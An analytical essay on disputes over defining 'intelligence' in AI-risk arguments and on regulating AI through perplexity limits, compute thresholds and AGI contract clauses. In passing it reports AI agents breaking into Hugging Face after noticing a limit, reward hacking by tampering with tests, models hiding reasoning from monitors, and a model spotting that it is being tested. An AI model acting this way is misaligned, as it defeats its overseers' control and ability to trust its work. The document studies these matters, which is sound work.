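Nick Bostrom named the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis in 2012, because he pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine's only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything into paper clips, including people. Russell's more everyday example, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, is that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start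 refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

The arguments don't all use "intelligence" in quite the same sense. In the comparison with animals, it covers whatever separates people from gorillas, including language and the ability to teach. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and ethics is presumably one of those domains. In the orthogonality thesis, however, he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to an end.

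The thesis is also only about what is possible. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This doesn't show that its goals will probably be harmful, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for treating the first claim as if it established the second. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everybody, accept in the online supplement *Orthogonality* that the thesis doesn't show how hard it is to give an AI one goal rather than another. They argue separately that this is hard, based on how developers train AI.

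### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the standard argument fails because a key word changes its meaning partway through. The same mistake would let someone conclude that the side of a river lends money, because banks lend money and the side of a river is a bank.

They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think both are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to question whether paper clips are worth making. The premise about goals holds only for instrumental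 intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon also consider whether instrumental intelligence alone could make a machine uncontrollable. An ordinary program for the board game Go considers only moves on the board. To be dangerous, it would have to consider more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. If it can realise such things, they ask, why couldn't it also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go?

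Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that doubting the importance of winning is not a way of winning, unlike robbing the bank or staying switched on. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but expects it to judge any change by the goal it already has. A paper-clip maker that considered protecting ecosystems instead would judge both options by how many paper clips they led to, and would usually carry on as before. It might switch in exceptional cases, such as when a stronger AI promised it a huge number of paper clips for doing so.

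His reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true. He adds that even if they were, people might not be safe, since the true morality could favour replacing them with something happier.

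Häggström is right that a machine can look for new ways to reach a goal without questioning the goal itself. But his paper-clip maker keeps its goal because he assumes it has a single, stable one, and he concedes that this makes part of his defence circular. When people reconsider a goal, they usually weigh it against something else they care about. A system trained on human writing might have many conflicting tendencies, and we can't work out from a definition of intelligence how it would resolve them.

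The danger argument still works if "intelligence" refers throughout to skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A machine far better than people at this, in every subject that matters for gaining power, might escape control, and its skill wouldn't determine its goals. The argument also works with the broad sense of the word if its defenders claim only that some disastrous goals, rather than all goals, are compatible with general intelligence. Many highly intelligent people have reflected on their goals and gone on to do terrible things. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't attribute this risk to superintelligence.

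Other critics reject the separation of intelligence from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true, but intelligence that serves an organism's own needs can still be dangerous to others, as a fox's is to hens. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the orthogonality thesis and uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. This avoids the ambiguity in "intelligence", but leaves open whether a very capable system would have any wisdom.

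### Mitchell against Russell

Melanie Mitchell also doubts that intelligence and values can be separated. She debated the dangers of AI with Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. The motion was that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021), and that wording made an argument about definitions almost inevitable.

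Mitchell argued that a general-purpose machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that people have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, so in his view such a machine would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. He also said that it's very difficult to write down everything people want as a single objective. The Computing Community Consortium reports that he gave the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family.

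Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, discusses Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. She argues that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would restrain a machine's pursuit of its objectives, though she says she can't prove this. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she adds that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which somebody could insert goals. Her objection is about what can be built as well as about the word "intelligence". If it were only about the word, it would achieve little, because people would still have to stop the machine even if we called it unintelligent. But if she is right about what can be built, nobody can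 build the machine Russell fears, and renaming it won't help his case.

People's abilities and values develop together, but understanding what others want doesn't always make someone considerate. A confidence trickster needs to understand his victims very well in order to rob them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand the effects of its actions perfectly and not count them as problems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligent AI could do brilliantly in a written ethics exam without its answers having any influence on its actions.

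Language models provide some evidence for both sides. They are usually good at working out what people mean, so a climate machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally looks less likely than it did in 2019. But the agent that hesitated before attacking Hugging Face still went ahead, which shows that a system can notice a limit and not keep to it. Mitchell also argued in the debate that true AI was still far away, which was a better reason not to worry in 2021 than it is now.

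The psychologist Steven Pinker uses both senses of "intelligence" against the danger argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he first argues that a superhumanly intelligent robot need not want to take over the world, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something", a claim close to the orthogonality thesis. He then calls the paper-clip story self-refuting, because an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains wouldn't make such elementary blunders, and he treats balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence. These claims are consistent if he means the machine's own goals. But then balancing those goals protects people only if the goals include people's interests, and Russell thinks developers don't know how to ensure that.

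Russell's reply in the debate shows that the danger doesn't depend on whose definition of intelligence is right. But he assumes, without showing, that someone will build a machine that relentlessly pursues a single objective. He bases this assumption on how AI researchers have traditionally specified objectives, and it fits today's language models less well than it fits a chess program.

### Doing without the word

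In the party game Taboo, players have to describe something without using the obvious words. Luke Muehlhauser recommends doing the same in discussions of AI in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, part of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He replaces "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which Yudkowsky proposed in 2008.

"Optimization" here means steering events towards the outcomes one prefers. "Cross-domain" means doing this in many kinds of situations. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" means taking resources into account. If Bill Gates gave Muehlhauser ten billion dollars, Muehlhauser could achieve far more of his goals without being any more intelligent.

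Yudkowsky measures optimization by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, and he divides that by the resources used to get a measure of intelligence. Suppose a small system uses 2 units of computing to achieve an outcome that only one in 4,096 possible outcomes would equal. That means halving the possibilities 12 times, which counts as 12 bits. A large system uses 10 units to achieve a one-in-a-million outcome, or about 20 bits. The small system scores 6 and the large one scores 2, so the small one is three times as intelligent by this measure. But the large one is much better at achieving its aims, which should matter more to anyone worried about losing control.

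In the comments on Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He preferred to ask how a system's output on a task changes as each of its inputs changes. His question is also more useful for judging danger, because a company can give a successful system ten times as many computers.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the division and use "intelligence" as a label for the ability to predict and steer the world. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another of the book's online supplements, they compare the word to "engine". A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion.

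They separate prediction from steering because only prediction has a single standard of success. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she is right about the 80%, reporting it gives her an average score of −0.50, while reporting 99% gives her −0.93 because her score is so low on dry days. She does best by reporting what she believes, so two excellent forecasters with the same information will give nearly the same forecast. Steering is different because two excellent generals may want opposite outcomes. In these terms, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that getting better at prediction doesn't determine which outcomes a system steers toward.

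Defining intelligence as the ability to "predict and steer" avoids the question of whether a machine really thinks, but it still covers many abilities. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost anybody, and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games better than any person, yet nobody fears that either will take over the world. When Yudkowsky and Soares define smarter-than-human AI in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they have to include whatever "spark of generality" separates people from chimpanzees, so their definition replaces the word "intelligence" without explaining what that spark is.

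### The fire and the gorilla

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the argument that AI is dangerous requires an explanation of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they point out that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not she understands the chemistry. They add that people made fire long before they understood combustion, and that people can likewise build intelligent machines without understanding intelligence.

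The point about making fire is well supported, since developers have built very capable models without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The point about burning shows that people can be harmed by something they don't understand, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. People who knew no chemistry had seen fires and knew what burned and how quickly flames spread, but nobody has seen a machine take power from humanity.

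A closer comparison is the possibility, raised by the physicist Edward Teller in 1942, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had seen such a fire, so his colleagues calculated how much energy nuclear reactions in the air would release and how fast the hot gas would lose energy. They found that the losses would be greater and the reaction would die out. They were right to take the danger seriously before anyone had observed it, but to assess it they needed an exact account of how it would happen. Nobody has a comparable calculation showing that AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

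The comparison with gorillas also doesn't explain how machines would gain power over people. Bostrom told NPR in 2015 that intelligence explains our power over other animals, so machines that exceed human intelligence could be very powerful relative to us, just as the fate of gorillas now depends on what people do. Notes from the Circus objects that this makes listeners picture themselves as helpless without identifying which abilities would put us in the gorillas' position. Someone making the argument would have to specify what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

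A 2026 article in Persuasion makes a weaker objection, that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so people and machines can't be compared on it. Russell had already answered a similar argument from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who held that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. One species can dominate another without being ahead on every dimension of intelligence, or even on a single agreed scale.

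Russell's answer doesn't help identify which abilities matter. An unarmed person alone in a forest has no power over a gorilla. People threaten gorillas because they have guns, chainsaws, roads and markets. Gorillas also never designed people, tested them or controlled their electricity supply. Pinker thinks that without human cooperation a hostile AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", since it would need people to build its processors and robots. But companies are already connecting agents to bank accounts and software, so some people will cooperate without meaning to help a machine gain power.

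### The argument as a list of capabilities

Someone who wanted to make the argument without the word "intelligence", or any synonym for it, would have to defend claims like these:

1. A system can do particular things well enough to beat the people who are trying to stop it.
2. It has, or can get, the access that turns those abilities into power, such as money, computers and someone to do physical work.
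3. It keeps pursuing something people don't want, and does so in ordinary use as well as in contrived tests.
4. It can continue after people notice, by hiding, copying itself or defeating attempts to shut it down.
5. It can do irreversible harm before people, with AI systems of their own, can respond.

The abilities Yudkowsky and Soares suggest are scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning. Each needs separate evidence, because there may be limits to what thinking can achieve. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unlimited mental ability wouldn't give unlimited skill in the world, since some things, such as the behaviour of a human brain, are too hard to predict. An AI might design drugs better than any chemist but be unable to predict what a particular government minister will do next month.

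The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the claim about getting access. But the company recovered, so the attack doesn't show that the agents could have kept what they had taken.

Separating the claims also helps people see where they disagree. Suppose one person gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and another gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying the chances gives about 33% for the first person and 3% for the second. The first person considers the danger about ten times as likely, even though neither thinks any step is impossible. These numbers are only illustrative, and AI could do enormous harm in other ways, for example by obeying a dictator.

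A list could still miss the ability that turned out to matter. A chess player can be sure that the program Stockfish will beat her, even though she can't list the moves it will use. Russell likewise compares switching off a superintelligent machine to trying to beat AlphaGo, a champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". This is a good reason to list skill at finding unexpected ways around opposition as a separate ability. But we are confident about Stockfish because it has won a huge number of games under fixed rules. No machine has a record like that in struggles for power, so the evidence has to come from smaller contests, such as tests of whether AI agents can get around a company's safeguards.

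If people argued about the list, they wouldn't have to decide whether a paper-clip maker counts as intelligent, or whether intelligence has one dimension or many. Nobody could be accused of equivocating on "intelligence" either, because the arguments wouldn't use the word. But people would still disagree about whether a system capable enough to take power would reconsider a destructive goal. Mitchell's claim that broad ability brings restraint is a prediction about such systems, and Russell would dispute it however it was worded. People would also still disagree about whether training produces stable goals, and whether a machine could use its abilities to gain power against determined opposition.

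## What happens when a rule needs a measure of intelligence?

People arguing about the dangers of AI can replace "intelligence" with a list of capabilities when the word is unhelpful, but people who write rules have less freedom. If a rule limits how intelligent AI may become, somebody has to decide whether a company has broken it, and the company may well dispute the measurement.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape people's control if it were far beyond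 their understanding. The off-switch game gives some support to this, since control in that game depends on how people's judgement compares with the machine's. Altman and Brockman would check models against the limits using perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests.

### How log-perplexity works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure perplexity, a developer takes text the model didn't see in training and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. It works like the rain forecaster's score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

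Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e to the power of 0.77, or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

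Text prediction can measure intelligence because it takes knowledge: a model that can predict what follows "the third angle is therefore" knows some geometry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics that Pachocki and his colleagues had thought about for years. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

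Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary benchmarks because each benchmark is informative for only a limited range of models. GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those two models would have got almost nothing right on most modern tests. Log-perplexity has stayed informative across these generations. It also doesn't depend on whether people or machines did the research behind a model. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could rapidly produce many improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up.

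He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers wouldn't cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

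### What the number leaves out

The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because log-perplexity doesn't measure a model relative to people, as an IQ score does for a person. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people against language models in 2022 and found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models. By this measure, AI was already ahead of people before ChatGPT existed. Limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people" would therefore need other tests to establish which level of log-perplexity is too far ahead.

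Pachocki admits four problems with the measure. The simplest is that nobody cares about log-perplexity for its own sake. It doesn't correspond to any particular task, so a government that set a limit of 0.70 wouldn't know what it was preventing.

He also acknowledges that log-perplexity has an unknown floor. No model can predict text perfectly, because the earlier text doesn't fully determine what a writer will write next. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the removable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were 0.20. So a step of 0.08 might be enormous or fairly ordinary, and someone setting a series of limits would not know how far apart to put them.

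Laboratories also use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently, which is another problem. Suppose one model reads "unhappiness" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.1, while another reads it as three tokens and gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.1. Both predicted the word equally well, but the first has a loss of 2.30 per token and the second has a loss of 0.77. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would fix the tokenization problem, because both models would then have a loss of about 0.30 bits per letter.

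The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Microsoft could, because OpenAI let it use the test and both companies divide text in the same way. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman gave the log-perplexity of Microsoft's MAI-2 Base as 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared only by shape, not by height. Anthropic's published losses, which are all below 0.32, therefore don't show that its earliest Claude was better than every OpenAI model.

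Pachocki also admits that log-perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity, and Anthropic's chief science officer centred his reply on this point.

### GPT-4.5 and o3

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

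机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. For comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5. If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to stop GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but could have released o3, which scored 149. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

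A given drop in pretraining loss doesn't seem to bring a fixed gain in capability. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its public index to April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. 机器之心 reports a METR analysis in which OpenAI's loss fell about four to ten times as fast as before, while capability scores didn't speed up by nearly as much.

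Pachocki could answer that GPT-4.5 was the stronger foundation. He describes pretraining as creating abilities and later training as bringing them out, so the training that turned GPT-4o's foundation into something like o3 might have produced an even better model if applied to GPT-4.5. On that view, a limit that stopped GPT-4.5 first wouldn't be a mistake, because GPT-4.5 had more potential. But it is finished systems that affect people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been through reinforcement learning, and what it rewarded caused part of the trouble.

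Kaplan's numbers show conclusively that a limit on loss alone would not work. OpenAI did not quite propose that, since both of its essays mention other measurements, but it is unclear how much those would count. If the other tests could stop a model by themselves, they would stop o3, but then perplexity would be one warning sign among several rather than the basis of the standard.

### Making a model look worse

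Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Companies usually game benchmarks to make their models look better, but with a limit on loss they would want a model to look worse, and Kaplan thinks this would be easy. A developer could change how training ends, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model was trained on. Any of these could raise the loss without weakening the finished product, and customers wouldn't complain because they don't buy models for their pretraining loss. To lower a general capability score, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the score, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

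Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. They remark that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a z, and a developer trains a model to treat those tokens as practically impossible, so that each adds 100 to the total. Averaged over all tokens, this raises the model's log-perplexity by 0.1. That would move a model from 0.70 to 0.80, out of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities and back above the level at which the mathematical results began. An inspector who knew about this trick could exclude words with a z, but would then have to detect whatever trick the developer used next.

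Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow development, and they would accept it as part of a larger set of rules. Even an imperfect limit would slow companies that respected its purpose, though it would have the least effect on a company determined to get around it.

### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining might lead companies to take a smaller, cheaper model and improve it with very intense reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, such as passing a test by tampering with it, more training strengthens that behavior. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has linked some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

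Kaplan's evidence includes four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. So the models with stronger pretraining behaved better, or at least looked better to the auditor. Kaplan calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested. The comparison is also indirect, because it varies the strength of pretraining, while Kaplan's worry is about varying the amount of reinforcement learning.

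OpenAI worries about pretraining, because a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and monitors can't read unwritten reasoning. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found this, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. But he expects that developers can improve monitors along with the models. The two companies agree that they should avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but disagree about which stage of training is most important to slow down. Settling that would take an experiment comparing models that reached the same capability through different mixtures of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

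Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements. Developers would track the general capability of finished models, test directly whether models can evade monitors, and record how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. A company would also wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days.

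This set of measurements would have caught o3, but a general capability score comes only after training, when the company has already built the system the limit was supposed to prevent. The score also depends on who calculates it. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, explains that Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. A rule based on a company's private tests would leave the rest of the industry relying on that company to say where the limit was.

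### Counting operations

Legislators have already faced this difficulty and mostly chose to count computation. A common estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. A company knows the approximate figure before training starts, and an inspector can compare it with the company's computing bills.

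The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A program that only plays chess doesn't count, however much computation its training took. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its maker has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The maker can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold after considering such things as its benchmark results and number of users.

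California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining, so in this respect it avoids the blind spot that Kaplan found in loss. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. These included some of the most capable models available. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to Kaplan. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold still has some general duties, but it doesn't have to publish the law's transparency report for a new model below that threshold.

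Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that such laws depended on larger-scale pretraining being the route to greater capability. Caputo thought pretraining might be "hitting a wall" as companies turned to reasoning instead. The warning was right, but for a different reason. Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, and the thresholds weakened because companies learned to get more from each operation. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

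Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June. That would cover more of the models that matter now, but any fixed threshold goes out of date as training takes less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of capability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A threshold lowered to keep up would cover more and more small companies training models no better than old ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also said that Anthropic doesn't know how much computation other developers use, so it isn't clear how he could be sure the threshold had that effect.

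### A ban and a change of name

A threshold that only triggers paperwork can be rough, but a ban needs a better measure because a company on the wrong side of it has to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

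This objection applies to any list of precursors. A law banning superintelligence has to stop companies at some earlier sign, because it isn't safe to let them build it and then check whether it outperforms the best people at everything. But any sign early enough to be a useful warning will also appear in weaker systems. In 2023, writing most of an AI company's code or breaking out of a security test would have seemed like a good precursor to choose, and current systems have done both.

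If the traits describe only the leading models, the objection isn't very damaging, since the sponsors also want to pause advanced development and presumably don't mind covering those models. The objection becomes serious if the traits also fit ordinary software, because a business could then break the law with a product that nobody considers dangerous. Defenders of the bill would need to name, for each trait, a widely used program that it excludes.

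In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Because recursive self-improvement is a process and not a level of intelligence, Congress wouldn't need to rank machines against people, but it would still have to say how much human involvement is enough. Pachocki describes the extreme case as development that is "entirely automated with no human oversight". If a law used that description, a company could comply by paying one person to approve whatever the machines proposed.

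A name matters little to how a law applies once the law has a definition. A White House executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for all AI, but the legal definition stayed the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" Much federal law uses a definition from 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes a program that recommends films. In April, according to gentic.news, OpenAI had defined superintelligence in a policy paper as AI that could outperform the smartest people "even when they are assisted by AI". A government memo may therefore call an agency's spam filter Super Intelligence even though it falls far short of OpenAI's definition. This won't confuse a lawyer who reads the legal definition, but it might confuse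 voters who read that the government has bought Super Intelligence.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had more money at stake in a definition. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The definition in OpenAI's charter left plenty of room for argument about when a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". The board also had an incentive to declare AGI, since doing so would let OpenAI withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft, its largest investor.

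In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Accountants can check profits, but they have little to do with breadth or intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a very good advertising program, and a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. OpenAI also had another scale at the time, which did not mention profits. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* described its five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

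The companies revised the deal in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, including models made after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel confirmed the declaration. The announcement didn't specify what test the experts would apply. The clause therefore moved the disagreement from the definition of AGI to the choice of experts, since a panel of the four San Diego scholars would probably have said yes within months and a panel of their critics would have said no.

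A contract can work that way because the two sides need a decision they have agreed to accept, even if others think it's wrong. Buyers and sellers often let a surveyor set the price of a house for the same reason. But a surveyor can check what similar houses sold for, while there was no earlier declaration of AGI to compare with.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress. The two companies had as much money, expertise and inside information as anyone who has tried to define AGI precisely in law, yet they settled on payment terms that don't depend on whether AGI has been reached.

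### Lessons from drink-driving

Drink-driving law is a better model for writing a rule about something that is hard to define. Legislators wanted to keep impaired drivers off the road, but impairment varies from person to person and is difficult to prove, so they set a limit on blood alcohol, which a machine can measure. The limit doesn't define impairment. Some people drive badly below it, and police can still charge them if they have other evidence. American states have also lowered the limit over time, mostly from 0.10% to 0.08%, and Utah later went down to 0.05%.

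The EU's threshold works in much the same way. Its narrow purpose is to decide which companies have extra duties, so a company classified by mistake has to do some evaluations and reports but isn't shut down. Operations can be counted, and the Commission can include a dangerous model that falls below the threshold and change the threshold as technology improves. California's law is weaker on exceptions, but it also provides for revision by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Neither law requires anyone to decide whether a model is intelligent, though the EU does have to judge whether it is general.

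OpenAI's proposal has parts of this. Its first limit has a fairly narrow purpose, to hold companies back until they can monitor what they build, and the proposal allows for later limits. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Amodei wants the law to settle those questions, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model, whereas Altman and Brockman describe standards that the companies would share.

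A breath test works because the police control it, not the driver. With perplexity, each company would test its own models. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to report 0.819 on OpenAI's test. A shared limit would need test text that independent evaluators could use on every company's models and that no company had used in training. The evaluators would have to replace the text regularly, since any text that leaked could end up in the next model's training data.

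## Does the debate take attention away from benefit and control?

Keeping a perplexity test fair would take time that evaluators could spend on other work, and so does arguing about whether perplexity measures intelligence at all. People who call such arguments a distraction are making at least four different claims:

- Talk of intelligence and superintelligence uses up public attention.
- It directs research and money towards the wrong goal.
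- It shifts responsibility from companies to machines.
- It lets people dismiss what AI can do because the machine isn't "truly" intelligent.

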